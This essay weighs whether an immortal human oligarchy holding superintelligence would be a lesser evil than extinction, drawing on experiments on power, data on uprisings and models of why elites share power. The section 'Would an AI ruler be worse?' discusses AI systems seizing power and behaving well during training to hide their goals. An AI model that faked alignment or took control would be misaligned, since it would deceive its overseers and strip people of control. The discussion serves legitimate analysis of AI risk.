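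Herd thinks that mismanagement killed perhaps ten times as many people under dictators as malice did, though he notes that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but was willing to accept. This caveat matters a great deal because better advice does little for people whose deaths a ruler has already accepted. Stalin's government, for example, kept taking grain from Ukraine while people there starved.

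Herd gives a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains control of a superintelligence and keeps it, and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a horrible one, in which the ruler is a sadist or has no empathy. These ranges leave almost no probability for a world that stays mediocre. Herd considers such worlds, including ones with compulsory hero worship or a frozen traditional culture, but expects boredom, curiosity or good advice to end them eventually. He stresses that he is very uncertain and that he found almost no earlier analysis to build on.

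Herd describes secure power as purifying, meaning that long reflection makes a person's values more consistent. A mostly kind ruler would give up the cruelties that conflicted with his other values, but a mostly cruel one would give up his occasional kindnesses. So even if Herd is right about the process, it improves only rulers who were fairly decent to begin with.

### Leopold's two countries

According to cousin_it, the best evidence about absolute power is how rulers have treated the people least protected from them. Leopold II of Belgium reigned over the Belgians under a constitution and treated them well. In the Congo, which he owned personally, his agents killed and mutilated people to obtain rubber. The same man ruled both, so his temperament cannot explain the difference, which cousin_it attributes to his much greater power over the Congolese.

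The two cases differ in more than power, however, because Leopold also made a fortune from Congolese rubber. Herd would attribute the atrocities to greed, which a ruler with unlimited wealth should not feel. cousin_it anticipates this objection and points to rulers who have no use for their subjects. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, but that did not protect them. Herd replies that the United States wanted their land, whereas someone with galaxies to spare would not need to take anyone's.

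A ruler that rich would have no material reason to harm people or to keep them. cousin_it asks why he would choose humanity, with all its faults, when he could create beings he liked better. Even a ruler who cared about people might force his religion or ideology on them. cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and another attempt to create the New Soviet Man.

Herd relies heavily on the ruler having an honest adviser, but the ruler would choose what kind of adviser he had. Rulers have usually wanted yes-men, and cousin_it expects them to want a yes-man AI. Herd answers that a superintelligence would probably flatter its owner only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking, which would make it harder for him to deceive himself than it is for rulers with human courtiers. But Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful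 subjects, and that the same habit would lead them to ask for flattery. An ageless ruler might also forget within a century that he had given the order, while the AI kept obeying it.

If there are several rulers, cousin_it expects competition between them to make matters worse, because a ruler who spends resources on ordinary people has fewer left for beating his rivals, and so the rulers who care least about them would tend to win. Herd largely agrees about rivalry, so he prefers a single ruler, or a small group sharing one AI that no member can turn against the others.

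### Comfort and complacency

One reader of the debate doubted that comfort improves people at all. The reader argued that people often examine their lives because something has gone wrong and they can no longer distract themselves from it, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would never run out of distractions. The reader imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who would face difficulties, and whose mind would mature, only if the child asked for it. Few people would expect that child to become a wise adult, and a 50-year-old might not do much better.

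Herd replied that his argument did not depend on rulers changing their values, since an average person's goodwill, combined with enormous power and intelligence, would do most people a lot of good. This is easier to defend than his claim that secure power makes rulers better, but a ruler who does not improve will keep his faults for as long as he rules.

The reader also pointed out that a ruler might change himself for the worse before he got round to changing for the better. Suppose that each year he has a chance *a* of beginning the honest reflection that Herd hopes for, and a chance *b* of doing something that rules it out permanently, such as making his faith unshakeable. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that reflection comes first is about

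*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* at 2 percent and *b* at 1 percent, this is about two-thirds. It is still about two-thirds if both chances are a hundred times smaller, because the ruler just takes longer to do one or the other. An endless life makes it almost certain that he will eventually do something decisive, but does not make the better choice more likely.

A dictatorship spares the ruler arguments that might make him reflect. It also loses the gains that people with different moral views can make by trading with one another, as MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay. If one faction cares mostly about preserving wilderness and another about building cities, each can give way where it cares less, and both get most of what they want. A dictator doesn't need to bargain with anyone, so a cause that doesn't interest him may get nothing, even if supporting it would take very little of his resources.

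Physical safety would not end every fear, either. Another participant observed that many safe and healthy people still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd accepts the concern but thinks the easiest way to win people's approval is to make their lives better. He also suggests that the ruler could have his AI make everybody admire him, and that this need not do much harm. Readers who object to manufactured approval will find this less reassuring than Herd does.

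### Experiments on power

Psychologists can study power on a small scale by giving students control over other students' money. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 business students in Switzerland in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They randomly chose 162 as leaders, and each leader anonymously made one decision about how to divide points worth real money. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 so that the follower lost 60.

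The experimenters increased some leaders' power by giving them three followers. Others got a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points but made followers lose 180, and some got both.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The estimated chance that a leader would make a selfish choice doubled from the least powerful leaders to the most powerful. But other things changed along with power. The fourth option offered leaders three times as much money for behaving badly. It also split among three followers a loss that one would otherwise have borne alone, so a leader may have felt that he was hardly hurting anyone. Great power in real life usually also brings bigger temptations and spreads the harm over more people, so the results may still be a fair guide to how leaders behave, though a poorer one to what power does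 to a person's character.

The second experiment followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked the students what a responsible leader should do. About 97 percent rejected the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone this result. The 168 leaders in the final sample then made 15 decisions each. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, gained two more followers after the fifth decision and access to the very selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had called the selfish option irresponsible, 47 percent of those with little power never took it in their last ten decisions, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone.

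Bendahan and colleagues explain such behaviour with a simple model. A leader starts with *L* and gains *l* for each unit *x* that he takes. Beyond the amount *n* that social norms allow, each unit also costs him *c*(*p*) in guilt, where *p* is his power. The total benefit to him is

*U*(*x*) = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

He keeps taking as long as *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). In the model, guilt weakens as power grows, so powerful leaders take more. In these terms, Herd's optimism is that immortal oligarchs would already have everything money can buy, so *l* would be close to zero and even a weak conscience would restrain them. But if their power had also reduced *c*(*p*) almost to zero, we couldn't tell from the model which would be larger. They might also want things that never become plentiful, such as obedience or revenge.

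These experiments are some evidence against Herd. The student leaders were perfectly secure, since nobody could identify, punish or replace them. They still behaved worse when they had more power, so fear cannot be the only thing that corrupts.

Other experiments suggest that fear does corrupt some leaders. In five experiments reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead found that most leaders served their group's goals. But leaders who had a strong desire to dominate and were told they might lose their position withheld useful information and kept skilled members from having any influence. Later experiments by Charleen Case and Jon Maner, described in Wilson's *Why Groups Fail*, showed leaders undermining the cohesion of their own groups to stay in charge. Herd would predict this behaviour, and secure oligarchs should have less reason for it. However,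 Maner and Mead found that the selfish behaviour disappeared when the group was competing against another group, and the oligarchs would have no outside competitors to restrain them.

Some of the best-known evidence about power has not held up. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Adam Galinsky and others as evidence that powerful people become worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In its first experiment, people drew a capital E on their foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked correct to themselves and backwards to others. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which tracks repetitions of the study, lists one large attempt, from 2016, that did not find the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment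 in person and online and called their evidence mixed. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference, so their data are consistent with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

The experiments with money do not depend on that finding, but they involved students making a few decisions for modest sums. Nobody has observed how a person behaves after even 20 years of power they cannot lose.

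### Who gets to the top

Power may also look more corrupting than it is because dishonest people seek it. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, tested this in five studies with 1,366 participants. In one, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and reported the total. They believed that 14 or more would qualify them for a well-paid extra task, but the program always produced a total of 12. Sixty-three reported 14 or more. People with power at work were more likely to lie, and they also scored higher on dominance, a tendency to be forceful and get one's own way. Once Kim and Guinote took dominance into account, power no longer had a statistically significant effect.

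Power may attract dishonest people more than it creates them, according to one study, but its results support only part of that conclusion. The estimated effect of power fell from 0.36 to 0.30 after adjusting for dominance, so dominance accounted for a small share of it. The sample of 179 people is also too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. Power could both attract dishonest people and make people dishonest.

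Selection should be much stronger for world domination than for middle management. MacAskill, who expects would-be global dictators to be unusually sadistic and psychopathic, thinks they would be likelier than an average person to do such things as torture their enemies for entertainment. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others, but agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. If a share *s* of the population is malevolent, and such people are *r* times as likely as others to gain control, the chance that a given ruler is malevolent is

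*rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

When *s* is 1 percent, a ruler has a 10 percent chance of being malevolent if *r* is 11, and about a 23 percent chance if *r* is 30. Herd's upper limit of 10 percent therefore assumes that the struggle for control favours malevolent people by no more than about 11 to 1, unless they are rarer than he guesses. Nobody knows the ratio, but a contest that rewards ruthlessness could easily favour them by more.

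If ten oligarchs each independently have a 10 percent chance of being malevolent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is, but only about one chance in 7,000 that a majority are. The group would therefore be much safer than a sole ruler if it voted on everything, but much less safe if its worst member could push the others aside. Independence is a generous assumption, since people who seize power together have usually chosen one another.

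### Would an AI ruler be worse?

Whether human oligarchs would be the lesser evil depends on the alternative. One alternative is that AI systems take power for themselves. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas developers can monitor an AI closely and reward it for being honest and kind. He also argues that an AI is less likely to be vengeful or sadistic, or to make a catastrophic blunder, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid blunders as well.

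Davidson acknowledges that only some AI systems and some people would seize power, and that these may be worse than average. This could matter more for AI because its possible values vary more widely than human values, so the worst cases may be further from anything people would want. But he thinks taking power depends mainly on a willingness to break rules, and training that fails to make an AI obedient might still give it fairly decent goals. He also agrees with Herd that many ruthless people are ruthless for practical reasons and might behave better once secure.

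He raises one of the main objections himself, which is that future AI systems will probably learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for being productive, with less training in kindness. If such systems took over, they might pursue efficiency in ways that have little value for anyone.

On LessWrong, critics of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that Davidson's case holds only if aligning AI is easy. A sufficiently clever system would behave well during training whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would reveal little about them. AI systems have also often learned goals that their trainers did not intend. And hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, while an AI with strange goals might kill everyone in pursuing them.

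One participant questioned whether human rulers would differ much in that last respect. Earlier conquerors needed other people, but a Hitler who could replace anybody with a machine or a designed person he preferred might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. A critic answered that, apart from physical comfort, most of what people want is something from other people, such as their love or fear. The first participant expected AI companions to be better company than humans by almost any measure, so a dictator who didn't care about people might not miss them.

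The critic still preferred a cruel human regime to extinction, because survivors might one day improve their world. This is a strong reason to prefer an ordinary tyranny to extinction, but it does not apply if immortal oligarchs really can keep control for ever, because their subjects could then hope only for as much freedom as the rulers chose to allow.

### When anyone could destroy the world

The other evil is that too many people gain the power to destroy civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, whose effects are mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons are hard to build because they need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what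 would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something dangerous, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and among billions of people a few would gladly kill everybody. If we could discover a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, survival may require extraordinarily extensive policing. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant.

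Suppose a million people can build such a weapon, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in any year. The chance of catastrophe is then about 10 percent a year and 63 percent over a decade. Defences that stop 99 attacks out of 100 cut the risk to about 1 percent a decade, but the risk over a thousand years is still 63 percent. A free society would have to keep reducing its yearly risk, as would oligarchs trying to keep power for ever.

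Herd argued in *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024) that widespread access to advanced AI would create this situation. He expected AI systems able to improve themselves to spread to more and more people unless somebody stopped it. Their owners could use them to invent new weapons or build still more powerful AI. Whoever attacked first might win, so the most vicious owners would have the advantage. A free society would need a defence against every kind of weapon, including kinds nobody has thought of. Preventing people from developing these weapons would take close surveillance of laboratories and computers everywhere, and whoever ran it would already hold something like the power that wide access to AI was supposed to prevent.

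cousin_it replies that defences advance too. If somebody designs a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can design a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a government's AI can block a cyberattack. Larger weapons are easier to detect, and large states will have the best AI for detecting them. He expects that private AI would let people resist their rulers in small ways and look after themselves, but would not let them end the world. When another participant objected that a single weapon without a defence would be enough, he conceded that something of the kind might exist. He considers the danger from absolute rulers much more certain.

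He also argues from history that spreading power usually helps the people it affects, and notes that India's huge famines under British rule ended with independence. The economist Amartya Sen attributed this to elections and a free press, because a government that lets people starve then risks public criticism and losing office. If Sen is right, the example is a good reason to let people remove their rulers, but it is little evidence about whether it is safe to let everyone have an AI that can design weapons.

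Some arrangements fall between these extremes. One reader observed that companies already sell access to powerful AI to almost anyone while blocking help with weapons, and suggested that the public could set those limits and make it harder for any company or head of state to seize the system. Herd concedes that surveillance might be divided among many parties, with encryption to protect people's privacy. Arrangements like these might meet Bostrom's conditions without an oligarchy. Neither debater wants an oligarchy, and both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence yet, or that it have good values of its own instead of obeying its owners. The lesser-evil argument becomes relevant only if people cannot achieve any of these alternatives.

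### Betting against extinction

Suppose that they cannot, and that the only choice is between an oligarchy and certain extinction. Count a good outcome as 1, extinction as 0 and a horrible outcome as −*x*. If the oligarchy has a probability *p* of turning out horribly and otherwise turns out well, its expected value is

(1 − *p*) − *px*

This is greater than zero only if *x* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. The gamble beats extinction if *x* is below 9 when the chance of horror is 10 percent, or below 99 when it is 1 percent.

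Someone who sets *x* at 9 thinks nine good worlds would exactly make up for one horrible one. Someone who sets it at 50 should reject the oligarchy at a 10 percent risk and accept it at 1 percent, and both risks are within Herd's range. A third person may think no amount of happiness can make up for billions of people being tortured forever, and would refuse at any risk above zero. All three could agree with Herd about the probabilities and still disagree about what to do, because evidence about rulers can't settle how bad a horrible world would be compared with an empty one.

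Comparing the oligarchy with certain extinction also makes it look unusually good. If spreading AI widely has a probability *e* of causing extinction and otherwise turns out well, the oligarchy is better only if *x* is less than (*e* − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of extinction without the oligarchy | Oligarchy wins at a 10% risk of horror if *x* is below | Oligarchy wins at a 1% risk of horror if *x* is below |
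|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 99 |
| 50% | 4 | 49 |
| 20% | 1 | 19 |
| 5% | Never | 4 |

The word "never" depends on the assumption that a horrible outcome is no better than extinction. If cousin_it is right that defences will mostly keep up, the bottom row applies, and an oligarchy is hard to justify there even on Herd's most optimistic estimate.

MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If extinction is therefore worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limits of 9 and 99 fall to 4 and 49.

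The calculation also leaves out objections to the rule itself, such as the republican objection that even well-treated subjects are not free. Someone who shares that objection might count a kind oligarchy as 0.5 instead of 1. With extinction back at 0, this lowers the limit on *x* at a 10 percent risk from 9 to 4.5. But someone who thinks nobody may risk everyone else's freedom without their consent would not accept the bet at any value of *x*.

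## Can entrenched control be undone?

Risking an oligarchy would be less alarming if people could get rid of it when it turned out badly. Many rulers who looked immovable have lost power. Some fell because their subjects stopped obeying or their soldiers refused to shoot. Others gave up some of their power to avoid losing all of it. These things happened because the rulers needed other people, so whether people could remove immortal oligarchs or make them share power depends largely on what the oligarchs would still need people for.

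### Government by opinion

Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, was surprised by how easily the few govern the many. Force is always on the side of the governed, he argued, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to win over the soldiers who enforced his rule. By opinion, Hume meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that the rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. He thought fear and rewards could strengthen a government but never sustain it alone. A tyrant can overpower only a few people by his own strength, so people fear him only because they expect others to carry out his orders.

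People living under an entrenched government may be wrong about what others will do. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak. A government can therefore look unshakeable and still collapse after a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

Suppose ten factory workers all hate the government. One will protest even alone. Two will join once they see two people protesting, and the other seven will join once they see three, four, and so on up to nine, respectively. So only the first worker protests. Then a policeman insults one of the workers waiting for two protesters, and she becomes willing to join just one. Once she joins, the other worker who was waiting for two does too, then the one who was waiting for three, and so on until all ten are protesting, though nine of them have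 the same opinions as before. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 so fast that it surprised both its leaders and its opponents.

A long, quiet reign is therefore weak evidence that subjects are content. But the oligarchs might know more than earlier rulers did. A participant in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* suggested that surveillance and mind-reading technology could keep rulers permanently ahead of any revolt. Rulers who knew what would lead each worker to join a revolt could apologise to the insulted woman, or arrest her, before she joined one. In the version where rulers shape their subjects' approval, people have no hidden opposition to reveal.

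### Crowds and soldiers

The best-known evidence on how often uprisings succeed comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The study counted a campaign as a success if it had a visible effect and achieved its aim within two years of ending. By that standard, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of violent ones succeeded. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) updated the count to cover 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019.

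| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute the gap between the two columns. They re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that followed the 2008 article. They report that the book misstated some results and that its conclusions do not hold under modest changes to the statistical models. They find no clear basis for thinking that nonviolence is substantially more effective, but also no evidence that it backfires. The book's website carries an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables from April 2026. In August, according to Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, Chenoweth and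 Stephan released a working paper whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

This dispute matters more for choosing how to resist than for judging whether entrenched rulers can fall, since campaigns of both kinds have brought governments down. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data leave out nonviolent movements that governments crushed early. The success rates are therefore probably too high. This omission is more important here than the dispute, because rulers with excellent surveillance would crush most of their opponents at that stage.

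Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, Stephan and Chenoweth found that large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. In Belgrade in 2000, police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević resign. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that some of the officers later explained they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd.

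Stephan and Chenoweth expected peaceful protest to produce more defections than armed revolt, but they found no statistically significant difference. This may be because earlier researchers grouped several kinds of disloyalty together. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated them and found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent ones. Shirking is hard to punish, because a soldier who fires over people's heads can say he missed.

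Refusal by civilians also matters. About 48 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without mass defections by the security forces. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, labour unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government. But strikes and boycotts can work only if the rulers need the strikers' labour or somebody needs the boycotters' custom.

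### Why uprisings now fail more often

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s, about twice as often as they have since 2010. In 2020, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements. Their average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent, and organisers relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. In 2025, Harvard Magazine reported that Chenoweth considered a decline in defections from the government's side even more significant than the reliance on street protest. Governments have trained police not to sympathise with crowds, removed officers of doubtful loyalty and used foreigners for the harshest repression. Saudi troops, for example, went to Bahrain, where an uprising failed despite mobilising 3.5 percent of the population. Elsewhere, that level of participation had almost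 always been enough for a campaign to succeed.

By a different measure, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard counts about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010 as defeats. But Kai Thaler (2026) notes in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* that protests led by young people recently toppled governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar. Nepal then chose its interim prime minister through a poll on the chat service Discord.

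Even the lower success rates would make permanent rule unlikely. If a regime faced one campaign every 30 years, each with a 34 percent chance of success, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of surviving ten campaigns over 300 years. At 8 percent, the rate for recent violent campaigns, it would have about a 43 percent chance of lasting that long, and a far smaller chance of lasting 3,000 years.

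A world government could not borrow foreign troops, though it could send soldiers from one continent to police another. Those soldiers would be less likely to have relatives in the crowd, but they would still be people who could change their minds.

### Why elites share power

Rulers can also lose control by agreeing to share it. Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich let poorer people vote, despite the prospect of higher taxes, because they feared revolution and nobody would have believed a promise to redistribute money later.

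In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years. When they can, the elite may offer them money or the vote. Money is cheaper, but the payments stop as soon as the danger passes, and the poor know it. The vote lets them go on taxing the rich in quiet years too. Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income without redistribution, *g* the yearly gain from redistribution and *r* the yearly income after a revolution. Let *q* be the chance that revolt is possible in a given year, and β the weight people give to next year's income relative to this year's. Money alone can prevent a revolution if

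*y* + *g* × (1 − β(1 − *q*)) ≥ *r*

If *y* = 10, *g* = 6, *r* = 14 and β = 0.95, the poor would get 16 a year in a democracy, so they would accept the vote instead of revolting. They would accept money only if revolt were possible in at least 65 percent of years. If it were possible less often, they would expect the payments to stop too soon, and the elite would have to give them the vote.

A more frequent threat of revolt can make democracy less likely, because it makes the elite's promise to keep paying believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may help explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. But if revolt is never possible, as is roughly the case for immortal oligarchs, the elite in the model concedes neither money nor votes.

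The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. This simplification is reasonable for a country where parties have formed and a coup would do a lot of damage. But oligarchs who kept all the weapons could cancel any election whose result they disliked, so their subjects would have little more reason to trust a grant of voting rights than a promise of money.

Fear may not have been the only motive. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped too, especially in winning the vote for women. Oligarchs who feared nobody might still decide that excluding everyone else was wrong. One faction might also recruit outsiders against another, but only if the outsiders had something useful to offer.

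Rulers can also learn from revolutions in other countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. A world government would have no neighbouring countries whose revolutions could frighten its rulers into reform.

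Even when a ruler wants to bargain, neither side can trust the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, attributes the persistence of bad institutions to this kind of commitment problem. A dictator might resign in return for money and immunity, but once he is powerless he cannot make his successors keep their word. Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 after losing a referendum but remained head of the army for another eight years. British police arrested him in London in 1998, seven months after he gave up that command.

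A dictator who gives up power in exchange for immunity needs that immunity to last for the rest of his life. That might be 15 years for an ageing ruler, but an ageless one would need it to last for ever, through every future change of government and public opinion. Immortality therefore makes it harder to persuade a ruler to step down, even if his subjects would happily grant him immunity.

### When rulers need nobody

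Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens fairly well largely because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put many more governments in this position. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace clerks, police officers and soldiers.

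A government now has to be careful how it treats its security forces and the part of the population they come from, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government predict unrest and stop it before it begins. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He also doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that was really good at organising protests against them. The public might get restricted versions while officials kept the full ones.

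People could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. Companies and states may automate because their competitors do, and at first people might enjoy lower crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues think human rulers could lose control as well, if they came to rely on AI to write and interpret their laws. An oligarchy might therefore lose power to its machines without its subjects regaining any.

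*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. People who saw their livelihoods disappearing might interrupt that progress while they could still vote and strike. A state can also need its people less and still answer to them. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. But it already had strong democratic institutions, and it still needed Norwegians to do almost everything else.

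As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a regime falls when 30 percent of its enforcement, human or machine, stops obeying, and that the machines always obey.

| Share of enforcement automated | Share done by humans | Human enforcers who must defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 75% |
| 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | Not enough even if all defect |

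If machines do 80 percent of the enforcement work, the regime survives even when every human officer walks out, because it loses only 20 percent of its enforcement. The officers lose the power to bring it down at 70 percent automation. Daily life need not change as the regime passes that point, and the officers might not realise they have lost this power.

In the illustration, every enforcer counts equally, which is unrealistic. A single engineer who could switch off all the machines could remove 80 percent of the enforcement. The oligarchs would have to keep her loyal, much as Roman emperors had to keep their guards loyal. Hume's argument stops applying to the oligarchs only when they can direct and repair their machines without anyone else's help. Even then, a fault or a successful hack might disable many machines at once, but the oligarchs' subjects could not count on that happening.

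### Rulers who could resign

Immortal oligarchs who cannot be forced out could still resign. Even a small yearly chance of resignation would add up over the centuries if it stayed constant. But the chance might shrink as they grew used to ruling, and they might have a good reason to wait each time they considered resigning.

The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem in *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983). An immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves for ever. Whenever she thinks of drinking it, she would do better to wait another day, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. An oligarch might sincerely want to hand over power to well-prepared subjects, who might be slightly better prepared every year. Each delay would be sensible, but together they would keep him in power for ever. A mortal ruler eventually has a last chance to resign, which may force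 him to decide.

The oligarch can also tell himself that staying keeps his options open, because he can still resign next year but may be unable to return if he resigns now. This reasoning favours staying even when he is quite unsure that his rule does any good.

Ten oligarchs would have to give up power together, because if nine resigned, the tenth would rule alone. Each would therefore want to go last. When the Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305, he made his co-emperor Maximian abdicate too. Diocletian stayed in retirement, but Maximian reclaimed the title within two years.

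They might promise to resign on a particular date. Let *S* be the value to a ruler of staying when that date arrives, *L* the value of leaving, *P* the punishment for breaking his word and *e* the chance that somebody can impose it. A purely selfish ruler leaves only if

*L* ≥ *S* − *eP*

If nobody can punish him, *e* is zero, and he leaves only if he wants to anyway. A ruler with a conscience might keep his promise because he made it. His subjects would have some reason to trust him if he had kept promises against his own interests for centuries, but none of those promises would have required him to give up control.

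A ruler who promises to give up power later could make the promise more believable by giving it up in stages, perhaps starting with the courts and then the police. But his subjects would have to keep trusting him for as long as he could reverse these steps. Once he could no longer reverse them, he would already have given up the power he had promised to surrender later.

### Setting an end date in advance

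An end date is easier to enforce if people set it before they give anyone complete power. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with emergencies and normally limited them to six months. This worked for centuries because other officials and the army remained loyal to the Republic. It stopped working when Sulla and then Julius Caesar took the office with armies loyal to them personally, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

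An expiry date in a law is not enough to end entrenched control. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By then the opposition parties that might have enforced that date had lost all their seats, and parliament renewed the act.

A safer design would make power end automatically unless outsiders renew it. For example, the oligarchs' police machines could require a new authorisation code each year from at least five of seven elected assemblies. Without the code, the machines would start obeying an elected government. The oligarchs would then depend on other people again, even if they no longer needed anyone's labour.

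This would work only if the oligarchs could not reprogram the machines, secretly build others or take over the assemblies before the codes expired. The first renewal would also have to come early, before the oligarchs reached lock-in escape velocity. They might also try to create an emergency shortly before each renewal. The assemblies would need a way to handle a real emergency without the oligarchs, or they might feel forced to renew the codes.

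### The right to resist

Locke thought people may use force against rulers who betray their trust. In the *Second Treatise*, he says that rulers who try to destroy their subjects' property or enslave them put themselves in a state of war with the people and lose their right to obedience. With no judge above both sides, the people may "appeal to heaven", by which he means fight. He thought this right would not cause constant rebellion, because people put up with many mistakes and usually revolt only after a long series of abuses has revealed their rulers' intentions.

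Subjects of the harsh oligarchs would clearly have this right. Subjects of the kind ones probably would too, because Locke also says that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with them, even if he does no further harm.

Modern philosophers often set stricter conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on revolution applies just war theory, which usually requires a just cause, proportionate harm, no better alternative and a reasonable prospect of success. Without that last condition, leaders could get thousands killed for nothing, including many who never agreed to fight.

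Allen Buchanan, who wrote the encyclopedia's earlier entry on revolution, sees a conflict between these conditions. The worst regimes give people the clearest cause to revolt, but rebel leaders may have to do terrible things to have a good chance of defeating them. One reason is that people who stay at home will enjoy any freedom the rebels win, so leaders may be tempted to force them to join. Acemoglu and Robinson's model avoids this problem by assuming that rebels can deny a share of the captured wealth to anyone who did not take part, but rebels cannot easily deny those people freedom of speech.

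Foreign help can make a revolt more likely to succeed. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, campaigns with open support from another state were more than three times as likely to defeat a government that used violence against them. *The Ethics of Revolution and Intervention in Revolution* (Buchanan 2025) considers when outsiders should intervene, but the oligarchs' subjects have no outsiders to ask for help.

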